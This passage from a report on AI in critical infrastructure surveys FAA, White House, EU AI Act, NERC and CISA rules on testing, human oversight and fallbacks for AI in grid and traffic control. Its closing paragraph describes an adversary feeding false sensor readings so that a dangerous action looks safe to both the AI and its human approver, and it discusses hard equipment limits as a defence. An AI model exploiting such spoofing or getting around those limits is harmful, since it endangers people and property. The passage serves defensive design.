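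The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes the same distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Testing can support approval of a fixed version, while a changing one would need continuing assurance. The roadmap also warns against treating AI as a person, since that can obscure which people are responsible. It recommends gaining experience with lower-risk uses before moving to critical ones. It is a plan for developing methods, so it contains no test that an AI must pass.

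For SMART, the more immediate rule may be M-25-21, a White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI. In their October letter, the lawmakers pointed out that the memorandum lists traffic control systems as "high-impact", a category that requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and adequate training for operators. They asked whether the Department of Transportation had put SMART in this category. The category could apply even if the department argues that SMART only advises, because the memorandum's criteria include whether an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision.

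### Electricity law and the meaning of a safety component

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lists as high-risk any AI meant to be a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including electricity supply. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. An AI that disconnects overloaded lines would very probably qualify. It is less clear whether a tool that suggests a cheaper switching plan for tomorrow would, particularly if the operator then runs its own N-1 check. The Act also exempts some listed systems that do only preparatory work and pose no significant risk.

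The Act requires a high-risk system to have risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It also calls for testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer sets in advance. This resembles the second kind of promise from the start of the report, that a limit holds with a stated probability, but the Act does not set the probability. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and requires oversight to account for people's tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

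These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including electricity, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act leaves most requirements for civil aviation to aviation law, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. This is one reason for EASA's proposal.

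Until then, European grid operators still have to keep voltages, flows and frequency within the limits in the Commission's 2017 regulation. Those duties apply to the result, so an operator can't excuse an overload by saying that an AI recommended the action.

North America has the same kind of rule, with explicit time limits. NERC's standards require operators to identify system operating limits. Exceeding the most serious of these could lead to instability, uncontrolled separation of the grid or cascading outages. An operator that exceeds one of those must return below it within a set time, never longer than 30 minutes. The standards also require certified people to staff the control positions, so a company could let an AI recommend actions but could not use it to run the control room without them.

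NERC's guidance on AI is advisory. Its 2024 white paper on machine learning in real-time operations treats the technology as support for operators and discusses risks such as poor data and overreliance. NERC's binding standards have no separate test for learned controllers. They require assessments of whether the grid is within its limits now and would remain so after credible failures, and an AI's proposals would have to pass those assessments.

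In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with Australian and other partners. Operational technology is the hardware and software that run physical processes, including equipment such as breakers and generators. The agencies advise owners to consider whether they need AI at all, test it away from live equipment, keep people responsible for decisions, and have a fallback if it fails. They say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology.

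The guidance is voluntary and gives no numerical standard for hard limits. It is useful because it treats the AI as a component that someone might attack. Most of the tests in this report assumed accurate measurements or random faults, but an intruder could choose false readings that make a dangerous action look safe to both the AI and the person approving it. The safest arrangement sends data to the AI but gives it no path back to the equipment. Automatic control requires such a path, so an operator who wants it also needs limits at the equipment itself that no command from the AI can change.
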